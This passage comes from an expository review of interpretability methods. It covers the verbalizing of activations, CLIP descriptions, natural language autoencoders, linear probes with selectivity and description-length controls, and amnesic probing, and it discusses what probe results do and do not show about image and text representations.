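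Other measurements fit this account. In the three models in the table, the first layers arranged images most like the earliest layers of DINOv2, and later layers arranged them more like its later ones. In Gemma, blurring the images changed the arrangement more at layer 1 than at the end. The overlap between the directions in which Gemma's image vectors varied and those in which its text vectors varied also rose, from 0.06 at the input, about what random directions give, to 0.53 at layer 19.

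Ogata and Nakashima tested at which layer a model's answer stops depending on the image positions. They added noise to those positions at one layer at a time and asked the model whether the pictured thing was alive. Noise at any layer up to 22 reduced Gemma's accuracy to 64.5 per cent, the score for always giving the more common answer. With noise at layer 24 or later, accuracy stayed at 95 per cent or more. This test scores correct answers, so it is better evidence of a handover than the coherence scores for LLaVA-Next. The depth of the handover varies between models. In Chameleon, which receives images as discrete codes, accuracy recovered when the noise was added at layers 8 to 11.

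A claim about what these models' representations encode has to name the layer, because the answer depends on which layer counts as the representation. If Gemma's input vectors count, the representation barely distinguishes a cow from a siren, and most of the distinction arises within the language model. At layer 21, a linear probe can read the concept. The 31 concepts are also easy to tell apart by sight, so none of these accuracies shows at what depth a model could separate a squirrel from a rabbit.

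GPT-J was never trained on images, but units in its layers 5 to 10 also help produce the captions. A correct name in a caption shows that BEIT's vectors and GPT-J together were enough to produce it, but not that the vectors were sorted by name.

### Describing a language model's activations

Researchers also use one language model, called the **verbalizer**, to describe the internal vectors, or activations, of another, called the **target**. The problem of attribution is easier to study here because an experimenter can control what each model has learned.

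Li, Ceballos Arroyo and colleagues (2026) examined two methods in *Do Activation Verbalization Methods Convey Privileged Information?* They call information "privileged" if one can get it by inspecting a model's internal states but not by prompting the model. In their tests, the target model processes a text that mentions, say, the United States, and the verbalizer has to name the country's currency.

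**Patchscopes** usually needs no training when the target and the verbalizer are copies of the same model:

1. Run the target on the text and save the activation at the last token in one layer.
2. Give the verbalizer a question or an unfinished sentence, and replace one of its own activations with the saved one.
3. Let the verbalizer continue the text.
4. Repeat this with the replacement at each of the verbalizer's layers. The answer counts as correct if any of the outputs contains it.

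**LIT**, short for Latent Interpretation Tuning, trains the verbalizer first:

1. Fine-tune the verbalizer to answer questions about activations, using a dataset called LatentQA.
2. Run the target on the text and save the activations at all its tokens in one layer.
3. Insert them into the verbalizer's first layer, together with a question.
4. Score the single answer that the verbalizer writes.

Li and colleagues compared both with a simple baseline, an ordinary copy of the model that received the original text and the question but no activations. The scores are average accuracies over six kinds of fact, including currencies, athletes' sports and product makers.

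| Method | Llama3 | Ministral |
|---|---|---|
| LIT | 0.64 | 0.61 |
| Patchscopes | 0.38 | 0.27 |
| Text only | 0.64 | 0.68 |

A model that never saw Llama3's activations does as well as LIT, so LIT's result in the first row can't show that it reads a good deal of knowledge out of them. The Patchscopes figure is also unstable. It rose from 0.38 to 0.49, still well short of the baseline, when Li and colleagues ran the same evaluation sequentially instead of in parallel on separate processors.

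In two exceptions to the average results, LIT beat the text-only baseline on athletes' sports (0.84 against 0.76) and their playing positions (0.66 against 0.59). Both differences were statistically significant. They might be evidence of privileged information, but they might also come from the scoring. An answer counts only if it appears in the first 20 tokens, which favours LIT because it was trained to answer briefly.

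Even when the scores are equal, the verbalizer must get something from the activations, because it has no other access to the text. Li and colleagues suspected that it gets the text itself. They trained another model on 8.8 million passages to reconstruct the target model's input from its activations at layer 15. With the activations of all tokens, the reconstructions were almost word for word, scoring 95 out of 100 on BLEU, a measure of overlap in wording. With a single activation, the best score was 13. For example, "After moving into Pizza Hut Park in 2005" was reconstructed as "after moving to the Emirates Stadium in 2005".

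They then gave the reconstructed text to an ordinary Llama3 and asked the same questions. With reconstructions from all tokens, its accuracy averaged 0.64 over the six tasks, the same as LIT's. The activations thus contain enough of the input for a verbalizer to recover "United States" and then supply "dollar" from its own training, so the score doesn't depend on whether the target model had ever connected the two.

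### When the two models have learned different facts

To separate the two sources, Li and colleagues invented people, each with a country, a favourite food, a favourite game and so on, and fine-tuned a target model on their biographies. Only a model trained on these biographies should be able to answer questions about the people.

In the first version of the dataset, each person's facts, such as their country or favourite food, were ones that the name suggested, and LIT named the right country 72 per cent of the time. In a second version, Li and colleagues shuffled the facts among the people, and LIT's accuracy on countries fell to 3 per cent. When a verbalizer read activations from the target trained on the shuffled facts, its answers matched the original facts better than the shuffled ones. It was giving the answer that the name suggested, although the target had learned a different one.

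A third version used invented names and answers. Li and colleagues varied which of the two models had been trained on this version. The scores below are averages over the six attributes.

| Trained on the invented facts | LIT | Patchscopes |
|---|---|---|
| Target only | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| Target and verbalizer | 0.24 | 0.35 |
| Verbalizer only | 0.27 | 0.37 |

The last row is the strongest evidence against both methods. The target had not learned the invented facts, so a faithful verbalizer should have scored zero, but both methods scored at least as high as when the target had learned them.

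The middle row is weaker evidence than it looks. For the last two rows, Li and colleagues used a larger set of people with at most ten possible answers per attribute, so a verbalizer that had learned the list of answers would sometimes guess correctly. Patchscopes also gets one attempt per layer. A linear probe on the target's activations scored only 0.18 to 0.38, so these activations may have contained little information about the people. That would partly explain why the verbalizers missed this information, but not why, in the last row, they produced invented answers that only they had learned.

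The same doubt applies to GPT-J's captions, because the animal experiment did not vary what GPT-J had learned. Li and colleagues' design would be easy to apply to images, though the size of the effect may differ because they studied text, using models of about 8 billion parameters.

### Descriptions that fit CLIP

A different approach trains the describer to satisfy the encoder. Esfandiarpoor, Menghini and Bach (2024), in *If CLIP Could Talk*, call their method EX2, for "Extract and Explore". Mistral-7B, a language model, writes descriptions of a category, such as a species of flower, in response to 25 different questions. Reinforcement learning then adjusts it to raise the reward

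R(d) = average over images x of [τ cos(image vector of x, text vector of d)] − β KL

where d is the description, cos is the cosine similarity that CLIP was trained on, and τ and β are constants. The KL term measures how far the model has moved from the original Mistral, and keeps its output readable. After training, ChatGPT sorts the descriptions by the information they contain.

If CLIP's vectors recorded mainly how flowers look, one would expect descriptions of petals and colours to win. For CLIP and a dataset of 102 flower species, the 2,550 descriptions divided as follows:

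| Type of description | Number | Share of all |
|---|---|---|
| Adds no information about the flower | 1,139 | 45% |
| Informative, but not about its appearance | 898 | 35% |
| Informative about its appearance | 512 | 20% |

A typical description in the first row is "Click to enlarge photo of" followed by the flower's name. One that gives a habitat, such as North America, belongs in the second row. Together, the descriptions raised CLIP's accuracy at naming the flowers to 73.7 per cent, from 63.3 per cent with 80 standard phrases, so they fit the images better for this task.

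The reward measures how closely CLIP's text and image vectors match, so a description that calls a flower North American may score well even if the image vector doesn't record that fact. CLIP learned from web images and their text, and "click to enlarge" presumably accompanies many web photographs, so the phrase may bring a text vector closer to the vectors of photographs in general. Mentioning a habitat might have a similar effect if pages about wild flowers tend to include one. Nearly every description also names the species, which alone could account for much of the match.

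The shares also depend on Mistral itself. It supplied the fact about North America, and the KL term keeps its descriptions close to what it would have produced without training. Measuring how much CLIP's scores changed the shares would require the same breakdown of Mistral's descriptions before training. However, Esfandiarpoor and colleagues did compare encoders, using the same language model and questions with seven of them. On flowers, 64 per cent of the descriptions were informative with ALIGN and under 2 per cent with EVA. Since the language model started out the same, the difference must come from training it against different encoders.

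EX2 is therefore more convincing for comparing encoders than for listing what any one of them contains. Even the comparison depends on the dataset. With CLIP, the informative share was 55 per cent for flowers and 84 per cent for birds.

### Rebuilding the vector from its description

*Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni, Ong et al., 2026) introduces **natural language autoencoders**, which test descriptions of activations by training two language models together. The first turns an activation into text, and the second tries to reconstruct the activation from that text alone. Reinforcement learning rewards the pair when the reconstruction is close to the original.

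Anthropic's *Natural language autoencoders* explains that the method uses this design because nobody knows what an activation encodes, so there is no correct description to compare with. Neuronpedia (2026), which hosts a public version, contrasts the mostly unsupervised training with that of earlier verbalizers. LIT, for example, learns from questions with set answers. An autoencoder's describer gets no reward for a plausible sentence unless the sentence helps rebuild the vector.

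This addresses one weakness that Li and colleagues exposed. A verbalizer that wrote the same likely-sounding text for every activation would fail, because the second model could not tell the activations apart. But a good reconstruction doesn't make every statement in the text true. Li and colleagues showed that activations can contain nearly the whole input. The second model is also a language model, so if it learns from a description what the input was about, it can work out much of the activation, just as the target did. In Anthropic's version, both models start as copies of the target and so share its knowledge, which is when a verbalizer's own knowledge is hardest to detect.

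*How robust are natural language autoencoders*, a reply that tests the method, gives the example of a description that mentions dogs when the text is a baking recipe. It describes such an account of the computation as unlikely to be true, but doesn't call it false, since the activation might have something to do with dogs.

Checks from outside the loop are more persuasive. For example, Anthropic reports that an early version of Claude Opus 4.6 sometimes answered English questions in other languages, and that generated descriptions helped researchers find the training data responsible. Researchers can inspect that data without trusting the descriptions.

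The same loop could be useful for image vectors. One could describe a squirrel photograph, delete either the animal's name or the words for its appearance, and see which deletion worsens the reconstruction more. The second model shouldn't be able to easily infer fur from "squirrel", or deleting the words for appearance would have little effect.

### Controls for generated text

Four controls would make it much clearer where the words in a description come from. Each changes one part of the system and keeps the scoring the same.

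In the no-representation control, the describer gets the question or the opening words but no vector. Its score comes entirely from its own training and from regularities in the dataset. The blind model in the question-answering test was one such control. When the input is text, the control should also include a model that is given the text itself, as in Li and colleagues' baseline.

A shuffled-representation control gives the describer the vector of a different picture, then scores the description against the original picture. This provides the baseline needed to interpret the score for the correct vector. When Schwettmann and colleagues paired images with the word lists of units selected for other images, BERTScore fell only from 0.385 to 0.363.

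Researchers can also shuffle descriptions within a category, so that one squirrel's description goes with another squirrel's photograph. If the descriptions still fit equally well, they convey only the category. If details such as "grey" and "on a fence" fit worse, the vectors must have conveyed something about the individual scene. Shuffling within a category is more informative about the contrast between perceptual and lexical concepts than shuffling across the whole dataset.

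The **random-encoder control** replaces the trained encoder with an untrained network of the same design and retrains the linear layer. An untrained network still passes on some crude information, such as how bright a picture is, and the linear layer can learn to use it. The control shows how much of the result depends on what the encoder learned. The untrained encoders in the caption experiment served this purpose.

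**A describer with different knowledge.** The other three controls can't detect details that the describer infers from something it identified correctly, such as a tree added because the vector conveys "squirrel". Detecting these requires changing what the describer has learned. A researcher could fine-tune GPT-J on stories in which squirrels live on beaches, leave the encoder and the linear layer unchanged, and caption the same photographs. If the new captions mention sand when the photographs show squirrels in trees, GPT-J had been supplying the surroundings. If the captions still mention trees, that detail came from the vector.

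Fine-tuning might also change how GPT-J responds to image vectors in general, so the researcher would have to check that captions for other animals stay the same. An easier version of the test uses photographs that contradict what the describer has learned, such as photographs of a squirrel on a beach or a zebra without stripes.

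## Linear probes for coarse and fine object labels

Linear probes don't use a language model, so their results can't include likely details that a language model added. Merullo and colleagues used probes to test one possible explanation for BEIT's weak captions, which is that BEIT's vectors distinguish squirrels from rabbits, but in a form that the linear layer couldn't pass on to GPT-J. If so, probes should recognise objects about as well from BEIT's vectors as from the other encoders'.

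### The probes and their results

Merullo and colleagues trained their probes on three collections of images.

| Training images | Test images | Fine labels | Coarse labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| COCO | COCO | 80 objects | 12 "supercategories" |
| CC3M | COCO | 53 objects | — |
| CIFAR-100 | CIFAR-100 | 100 objects | 20 groups |

A COCO photograph can show several labelled objects, so the COCO and CC3M probes gave each label its own probability and predicted every label above 0.5. A CIFAR image has a single label. The score was F1, which combines precision P, the share of predictions that are right, with recall R, the share of true cases that the probe finds:

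F1 = 2PR / (P + R)

Suppose a probe predicts "bus" for 50 photographs, 40 of them correctly. If the test set contains 100 photographs of buses, the probe's precision is 0.8, its recall is 0.4 and its F1 is 0.53.

BEIT did slightly worse than NF-ResNet50 and CLIP overall on COCO's supercategories, though it did well on accessories, vehicles and "outdoor" objects such as traffic lights and fire hydrants. It also did worse on the 80 individual objects. The gap was no smaller on the supercategories than on the objects. Merullo and colleagues had expected a smaller gap there, as there should have been if BEIT lost only fine detail. They conclude that BEIT encodes lexical categories strongly, but less strongly than the other two encoders.

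This complicates the paper's main claim. The main text mentions only that BEIT usually encodes fine-grained information less well, and the finding that it was also behind on the coarse labels appears only in the appendix. BEIT is behind even in the probes, which don't use GPT-J or the linear layer, so those two can't be the whole reason for its weak captions.

COCO allows only a rough comparison, however. Its ten animals are bird, cat, dog, horse, sheep, cow, elephant, bear, zebra and giraffe, and few of them are as easy to confuse as a squirrel and a rabbit. Many of its objects also come with a typical scene. A probe for "toaster" can do well by detecting kitchens, and BEIT's good results on vehicles and outdoor objects may only mean that its vectors encode what a street looks like. Some of CLIP's lead could also come from its longer vectors, which gave its probes more weights. BEIT's vectors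 have 1,024 numbers, NF-ResNet50's 2,048 and CLIP's 3,072, so for 80 labels the probes had about 82,000, 164,000 and 246,000 weights.

The CC3M probes matched the conditions of the caption experiment more closely. Merullo and colleagues labelled the web images by searching their captions for the names of the COCO objects, dropped objects with fewer than 1,000 images, and trained on the remaining 782,794 images. They compared the probe's F1 for each object with the F1 of the same word in GPT-J's captions. Objects the probe recognised generally appeared in the captions too, which suggests the linear layer passes on most of what a linear probe can find.

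The comparison is hard to interpret for BEIT because its captions tended to score higher than its probe. The probe did badly when trained on a different dataset, with an F1 for animals 0.3 lower than when it was trained on COCO itself. The labels may be part of the reason, since web captions rarely list everything in the picture. If captions mention only a third of the visible chairs, a well-trained probe will give a clearly visible chair a probability of about 0.33, below the threshold of 0.5. The probe's F1 for chairs would then be zero even if the vectors recorded every chair. Lowering the threshold for such labels would give a fairer comparison.

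On the fine labels of CIFAR-100, BEIT unexpectedly reached an average F1 of 0.57, compared with 0.47 for NF-ResNet50. This was the first time in the study that BEIT outperformed NF-ResNet50. Merullo and colleagues think resolution explains the result. CIFAR images measure 32 by 32 pixels and are far blurrier than the images either encoder was trained on, and BEIT may tolerate blur better because it learned to predict visual tokens.

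One could test this with little compute by shrinking the COCO photographs to 32 by 32 pixels, enlarging them again and retraining the probes, then repeating this at several sizes between 32 by 32 and the original. If resolution is the cause, BEIT should overtake NF-ResNet50 as the photographs get blurrier. If it doesn't, a likely alternative is the training data, because this version of BEIT was trained on ImageNet-22k, which covers roughly 22,000 categories, while NF-ResNet50 was trained on only 1,000. Testing the role of visual tokens needs a different comparison, for example with MAE, which doesn't use them.

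Whatever the cause, an encoder trained without labels supported naming better than one trained with them. This result is hard to reconcile with the idea that training on categories always makes them easier to read. The coarse labels also didn't produce the expected pattern on CIFAR-100.

### "Vehicle" and "furniture" are words too

Coarse labels don't stand for perceptual concepts, so the missing pattern doesn't count against the perceptual account of BEIT. In COCO, "vehicle" includes bicycles and aeroplanes, "furniture" includes beds, toilets and potted plants, and "sports" includes kites, skis and tennis rackets. People group these objects by what they are for, and the members of each group share few visible properties.

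An encoder that grouped objects only by appearance would place an orange closer to a sports ball than to a sandwich, although COCO labels both the orange and the sandwich as "food". Such an encoder might well do worse on coarse labels than on fine ones, because oranges look more alike than foods in general do. The probes therefore compared narrow words with broad words. They tested whether BEIT is better at broad words, not whether it represents appearance.

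A direct test would use labels such as "round", "striped" or "surrounded by water", but the labels would have to describe individual photographs. If they describe kinds of things instead, a probe can succeed on a representation that contains no perceptual information.

### Reading "lives in water" from a list of names

An encoder that recorded only which of four animals a photograph shows would give every photograph of a seal the same vector, regardless of the seal's appearance or location. This code is called **one-hot** because each vector has a single 1, in the position reserved for that animal, and 0s elsewhere.

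| Animal | Vector | Score with weights (1, 1, 0, 0) |
|---|---|---|
| Seal | (1, 0, 0, 0) | 1 |
| Dolphin | (0, 1, 0, 0) | 1 |
| Rabbit | (0, 0, 1, 0) | 0 |
| Squirrel | (0, 0, 0, 1) | 0 |

A linear probe trained on this code can predict "lives in water" perfectly. The weights (1, 1, 0, 0) give seals and dolphins a score of 1 and the others a score of 0. But the code doesn't represent flippers, a blue background or water. The probe learned that seals and dolphins live in water from the training labels, and stored this in its weights.

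CIFAR-100 groups seals and dolphins under "aquatic mammals" and rabbits and squirrels under "small mammals". A coarse-label probe could learn exactly these weights from an encoder that represented only the animals' names.

Other weights work just as well for other properties. The weights (1, 0, 1, 1) pick out the animals whose English names have an even number of letters, but this doesn't show that the encoder records spelling. There are 2⁴ = 16 ways to divide four animals into a yes group and a no group, and a linear probe on this code can produce all of them. With the 50 animals of Animals with Attributes 2, there are 2⁵⁰ ways, more than a thousand trillion. A probe can also produce numerical properties. If its four weights are the animals' average body masses in kilograms, it outputs the average body mass of each animal.

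Real vectors are messier than this, but the argument carries over. Suppose that for each category i there is a weighted sum sᵢ(x) = wᵢ·x + bᵢ that comes out near 1 for images of that category and near 0 for all others. For any property that belongs to a fixed set of categories, add up the sums for that set:

Σ sᵢ(x) = (Σ wᵢ)·x + Σ bᵢ

The result is again a single weighted sum, and it is near 1 exactly when the image shows something with the property. So you can decode any property that the category determines from a purely lexical code. This applies to all 85 properties in Animals with Attributes 2, because the dataset assigns them to kinds of animal rather than to individual photographs. A probe that predicted "stripes" or "claws" from CLIP's vectors could be using only the animal's name.

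A one-hot code can't support a label that varies within a category, such as whether a particular seal is on a beach, or predictions about a category absent from the probe's training data. If the training images include no dolphins, training never adjusts the weight for dolphins, so the probe has no basis for predictions about them. Researchers can therefore test probes for object attributes on unseen concepts to check whether the representation contains more than a one-hot code.

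Berdnikov and Liokumovich (2026), in *Sky sphere representation in language models*, applied such a test to a different kind of knowledge, the positions of objects in the night sky. They gave seven language models 25 unfinished sentences about what lies near an object, filling in the names of 188 stars, constellations and other objects. A linear regression trained on all the other objects then predicted each object's position on the celestial sphere from the model's internal vectors. The predictions were clearly better than chance in six of the seven models. At best they explained 65 to 85 per cent of the variance, with a median error of 12 to 21 degrees. The regression could not have done this if the models used a code with one number per star, because the vectors for the other stars would contain no information about the one left out.

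The result depended on the prompt's wording. With general prompts such as "the age of X is estimated to be", the signal almost disappeared from the eight directions in which the vectors varied most. The exception, gpt-oss-120b, could give coordinates accurate to within one degree for over 70 per cent of the objects when asked, so its weak probe result didn't mean that it lacked the information.

### Random labels as a control

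The one-hot example is an extreme case of a general worry, that a probe's accuracy may come from what the probe has learned and not from how the representation is organised. Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, proposed a way to measure this. They worked with ELMo, a language model that gives each word a vector depending on its sentence, and with probes that predict parts of speech from a list of 45 tags. Their **control task** gives each word in the vocabulary a random tag, which the word then keeps in every sentence. If "dog" draws the tag for adverbs, every "dog" counts as an adverb. The representation has no reason to reflect these tags, so the probe has to memorise them word by word. **Selectivity** is the difference between the two accuracies:

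selectivity = accuracy on real labels − accuracy on control labels

| Probe on ELMo's first layer | Real tags | Random tags | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 97.2% | 71.2% | 26.0 |
| One hidden layer of 1,000 units | 97.3% | 92.8% | 4.5 |
| One hidden layer of 10 units | 97.2% | 80.6% | 16.6 |

The large non-linear probe is a tenth of a point more accurate than the linear probe on the real tags, but it could have reached nearly the same accuracy on random tags, so its 97.3 per cent is weak evidence that ELMo's vectors are organised by part of speech. The linear probe does better on this test, though it still memorised enough to get 71 per cent of the random tags right. Alain and Bengio had compared probes to thermometers, but Hewitt and Liang prefer to compare them to craftspeople, whose results depend on their skill as well as on the material.

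Selectivity can also change which layer looks better. A linear probe scored 97.2 per cent on ELMo's first layer and 96.6 per cent on its second, but its selectivity was higher on the second layer (31.4, against 26.0 on the first). The first layer may score slightly higher only because its vectors make it easier to identify each word. *Designing and Contextualising Probes for African Languages* (2025) points out that a probe can learn that the vector for "walk" goes with "verb" without using anything about the word's role in the sentence. A probe could learn in the same way that the vector for "seal" goes with "lives in water", which is the one-hot problem described earlier.

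Researchers can apply the control to images, but only for some labels. If the labels are category names, assigning random labels merely renames the categories, so the probe learns them just as easily and selectivity is zero for any encoder. The control is more useful for properties that several categories share. Researchers could randomly divide the 50 animals into groups the same sizes as the real "lives in water" and "lives on land" groups, then train a second probe on the random groups. With a one-hot code, the random division is as easy to learn as the real one, so selectivity is zero, which shows that the code identifies each animal without representing where it lives.

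A result above zero would mean that animals with the same property lie closer together in the representation than expected by chance. The reason could be their appearance, their biological family or the words that appear with their names in captions. A result of zero would also be ambiguous, because with 50 animals and more than a thousand numbers per vector, a linear probe may be able to learn any division of the animals perfectly. Both accuracies would then be 100 per cent, and the result zero, however the encoder arranged its vectors.

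*Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a survey of interpretability, still presents high selectivity as a sign that a representation encodes the target property. *Probing via Prompting* (2022) questions whether random labels guarantee that all the control accuracy comes from the probe. Its probe, which works by prompting a language model, scored 74.48 per cent on random part-of-speech tags, only 19.80 points below its score on real ones. By the usual reading, that made it the least selective of the probes compared, but the paper's other tests pointed the opposite way. The objection has force because each random tag is assigned to a word, so if the representation identifies the word, the probe only has to learn which tag goes with it.

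A newer control is better suited to separating appearance from names. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) trains probes to predict whether an internal state, copied from a language model's step-by-step reasoning, will lead to a correct answer. States from early positions succeed more often, so a probe could do well by recognising the position alone. To rule this out, the paper shuffles the real labels among the states at each position and trains a second probe on them. The second probe can still learn how often each position succeeds, but nothing about individual states. All 50 main probes scored higher than their shuffled versions on AUROC (0.5 is chance, 1 is perfect), by an average of 0.284 for Llama 3.1 8B and 0.263 for Qwen 2.5 7B.

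Researchers could shuffle image labels within each category, as they can with generated descriptions. Suppose 80 per cent of the seal photographs and 10 per cent of the squirrel photographs show water, with equal numbers of each animal. Given only a one-hot code for the animal, a probe can score 85 per cent by answering "water" for every seal and "no water" for every squirrel. Shuffling the labels among the seals, and separately among the squirrels, leaves that score unchanged. Only an encoder that records something about the particular scene can do better on the real labels than on the shuffled ones. This test requires someone to label every photograph.

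### How many bits the labels cost

Voita and Titov (2020), in *Information-Theoretic Probing with Minimum Description Length*, replace accuracy with a measure that includes the effort of reaching it. Imagine that Alice has both the vectors and their labels, while Bob has only the vectors, and Alice wants to send him the labels in as few bits as possible. If both have a probe that gives the right label a probability p, sending that label costs −log₂ p bits: one bit at p = 0.5, but only about 0.01 at p = 0.99. Bob doesn't have the trained probe, though, so the total has to include the cost of getting it to him. In the version called the online code, it works like this:

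1. Alice sends a small first block of labels without any help from a probe, at log₂ K bits each if there are K possible labels.
2. Alice and Bob train identical probes on the labels sent so far.
3. Alice uses the probe to send the next, larger block more cheaply.
4. They repeat steps 2 and 3 until Bob has all the labels.

Nearly all the later blocks take few bits to encode if a few examples reveal the pattern in the labels. A probe that has to memorise the labels keeps making mistakes for much longer, and these mistakes add many bits to the total. Another version, the variational code, directly counts the bits needed to encode the probe's weights. The two versions gave similar results on ELMo. The table shows the variational figures for a probe with two hidden layers.

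| ELMo layer | Accuracy, real tags | Accuracy, random tags | Code, real tags | Code, random tags |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (words without context) | 93.7% | 96.3% | 163 kbit | 267 kbit |
| 1 | 97.5% | 91.9% | 85 kbit | 470 kbit |
| 2 | 97.3% | 89.4% | 103 kbit | 612 kbit |

At layer 0, the probe predicts random tags more accurately than real part-of-speech tags, because the vectors and the random tags depend only on the word, while a real tag can also depend on the sentence. The code is still shorter for the real tags. Voita and Titov repeated the layer 0 comparison with ten probe designs. Accuracy ranked the random tags above the real ones in eight of them, while code length ranked the real tags first in all ten. This consistency is an advantage over selectivity, which depends heavily on the size of the probe. The method is still in use, for example in *Evaluation Framework for Highlight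 Explanations of Context Utilisation in Language Models* (2025).

Description length could in principle detect a representation that encodes only animal names, as a one-hot code does. If an encoder gives "surrounded by water" its own direction, a probe can learn the rule from a few photographs. With a one-hot code, the probe needs at least one photograph of each animal to learn where it lives. For 50 animals and a yes-or-no property, this adds only about 50 bits, compared with about 37,000 bits to send all 37,000 labels without a probe. The difference would be easy to miss with hundreds of photographs per animal, and clearer with thousands of categories and only a few photographs of each.

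### What a name already tells

Pimentel, Valvoda and colleagues (2020), in *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure*, reject the question that selectivity is meant to answer. Whether a representation encodes a property or the probe has merely learned the task is, for them, a false dichotomy. They define the goal of probing as estimating **mutual information**, the amount by which knowing the representation R reduces uncertainty about the label T:

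I(T; R) = H(T) − H(T | R)

Here H(T) is the uncertainty about the label in bits, and H(T | R) is what remains once R is known. Nobody can compute the difference between them exactly, as *An information theoretic view on selecting linguistic probes* (2020) also notes, but a probe's errors give a lower bound on it. A better probe gives a tighter bound, so researchers should use the most accurate probe they can build, however complex. This contradicts the usual advice to keep probes simple.

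Pimentel and colleagues acknowledge that, under the same framework, a model's vectors never contain more information about a sentence's grammar than the sentence does, because processing can't add information. Likewise, no representation of a squirrel could contain more information about the animal than the photograph does. Linear probes are meant to measure how easily information can be extracted, and Pimentel and colleagues agree that the field needs a better definition of ease. Code length is one candidate, since it measures the probe's complexity as well as its errors.

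Their most useful contribution here is a quantity they call **gain**, which measures how much more information a representation contains about a label than a simpler version of that representation does. For language, the simpler version can be the word without its context, written as a one-hot vector. Most of the information needed to tag a word's part of speech is already in the word itself, and when they compared BERT, a language model, with such controls on this task in eleven languages, their estimate was higher for BERT in only five.

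For images, the natural control is the name of the category, C. The gain is then the information that the vector adds once the name is known:

I(T; R | C) = H(T | C) − H(T | R, C)

If the category fixes the label, as it does for "lives in water", then H(T | C) is zero, and the gain is zero for every encoder and every probe. This is true of all 85 properties of Animals with Attributes 2, so they can't show that a vector holds more than a name. They could at most show that it holds less than a name, if the encoder conveys habitat but can't tell the animals apart. Labels on individual photographs can vary within a category, which makes a gain possible. In the example with 80 per cent of seals and 10 per cent of squirrels in water, knowing the animal leaves an average uncertainty of 0.60 bits per photograph, and the gain would be the part of that uncertainty the vector removes.

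### Information that a model holds but does not use

These measures show what a probe can extract from a representation, but not whether the model relies on it. Elazar, Ravfogel and colleagues (2020), in *Amnesic Probing*, tested this by deleting a property from BERT's vectors and measuring how well BERT then predicted words. They trained a linear probe for the property, projected the vectors to remove the directions the probe used, and repeated this until a new probe did hardly better than always giving the most common answer. As a control, they deleted the same number of random directions.

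| Property | Probe accuracy | Most common answer | Word prediction before | After deletion | After random deletion |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start of a phrase | 85.1% | 59.3% | 94.0% | 94.2% | 93.8% |
| Type of named entity | 93.5% | 86.1% | 94.0% | 83.1% | 92.6% |
| Coarse part of speech | 92.3% | 31.8% | 94.1% | 61.9% | 89.7% |
| Fine part of speech | 89.5% | 13.2% | 94.1% | 12.3% | 56.5% |

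A probe can identify where phrases start with 85 per cent accuracy, yet deleting this information does not harm word prediction, whereas deleting fine-grained part-of-speech information severely impairs it. Across the six properties tested, probe accuracy had almost no correlation with the harm caused by deletion, although six is a small sample.

Part of the damage came from deleting so many directions. For fine parts of speech, the method deleted 585 of BERT's 768 directions, and deleting 585 random ones lowered accuracy by 38 points. Deleting the property itself lowered it by about 44 points more. The figures in the table also come from a setting in which BERT could see the word it had to predict. When the word was hidden, deleting phrase starts lowered accuracy by 0.8 points and random deletion by 0.3, so the property still mattered very little. Elazar and colleagues suggest that earlier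 layers may already have done whatever processing requires it.

In the COCO experiments, a probe that finds "bus" in BEIT's vectors doesn't show that BEIT depends on that information to predict hidden patches, or that GPT-J uses the same directions when it writes a caption. The steering experiments on LLaVA-Next came closer to showing that a model uses the information, because changing the category vector changed the description. One could also remove the directions that identify animals from an encoder's vectors, caption the photographs again, and check whether the captions stop naming the animals but still mention fur and trees.

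Even then, deletion can mislead, as the four-animal code shows. If an experimenter deletes the direction (1, 1, −1, −1), which separates the seal and dolphin from the rabbit and squirrel, no linear probe can separate the water animals from the land animals. But the weights (1, −1, 0, 0) still give the seal a higher score than any other animal, and similar weights single out each of the others. GPT-J could therefore still write "seal" and then add "in the sea" from associations learned in training, and the experimenter would wrongly conclude that the captions never depended on the habitat in the vectors. Testing with photographs of seals on grass would expose this mistake.

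## Probes for object attributes across vision and language models

A linear probe can predict "lives in water" from a representation that encodes only each animal's name, as long as its training data include every animal. Oneata and colleagues prevented this by testing each probe on concepts left out of its training data. For example, a probe for "has wings" might be trained on robins, bats and chairs, then tested on pigeons and tables. They tested ten trained image encoders and six text models to see which attributes each kind of model captures and whether image encoders trained with more language do better.

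### Two sets of attributes

The larger set of attributes comes from **feature norms**, lists of properties that people write down when asked to describe a concept. McRae and colleagues published norms for 541 concepts in 2005. Such lists omit some true properties. For example, participants mentioned teeth for tigers but not for cats, so a probe that correctly predicted teeth for cats would be marked wrong.

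Oneata and colleagues first discarded rare attributes and merged near-duplicates such as "used by soldiers" and "used by the army", which left 278. To fill the gaps, they then asked the language model GPT-4o whether each attribute was a common trait of each of the 1,854 objects in THINGS, a collection of more than 26,000 photographs. Its 515,412 answers make up **McRae×THINGS**. The number of concepts that "taste good" rose from 28 to 335, and the number that are "dangerous" from 121 to 299.

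They checked GPT-4o's answers against the human lists for ten attributes, and it agreed with 94 to 100 per cent of the listed pairs. This shows that GPT-4o rarely missed a listed property, but not how often it wrongly added one, since a labeller that answered "yes" to every question would score 100 per cent. Most of the positive labels for "tastes good" are GPT-4o's additions, and people would have to judge a sample to show how many are right. The labels may also favour text models slightly, if those models learned the same associations as GPT-4o from similar text.

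The second set, the **Binder ratings**, has neither problem. Binder and colleagues (2016) asked people to rate 534 concepts on 65 "experiential attributes", such as brightness, pain and movements of the upper body, using a seven-level scale. People rated every concept on every attribute, so no language model had to fill in missing ratings. But only 155 of the concepts are also in THINGS, so this test is much smaller.

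### From photographs to a score

For an image encoder and one attribute of McRae×THINGS, the method works like this:

1. Run the encoder on every photograph of an object, and average the last layer's vectors over all positions in the picture.
2. Average the results over the object's photographs, about 14 of them, to get a single vector e for the concept.
3. Train a logistic regression on four fifths of the concepts. It gives a concept the attribute with probability σ(w·e + b), where σ squeezes any number into the range from 0 to 1.
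4. Test it on the remaining fifth. Repeat with other divisions of the concepts, ten in all, and average the scores.

The score is F1, with a correction for guessing. If an attribute applies to a share p of the concepts, a probe that predicts the attribute at random with probability p has an expected precision and recall of about p, and so an F1 of about p. Oneata and colleagues subtract this amount, which averages 11.4 points, from the probe's F1 and call the result selectivity. Unlike Hewitt and Liang, they don't train a second probe on random labels, but this matters little here because such a probe would do no better than chance on concepts it hadn't seen.

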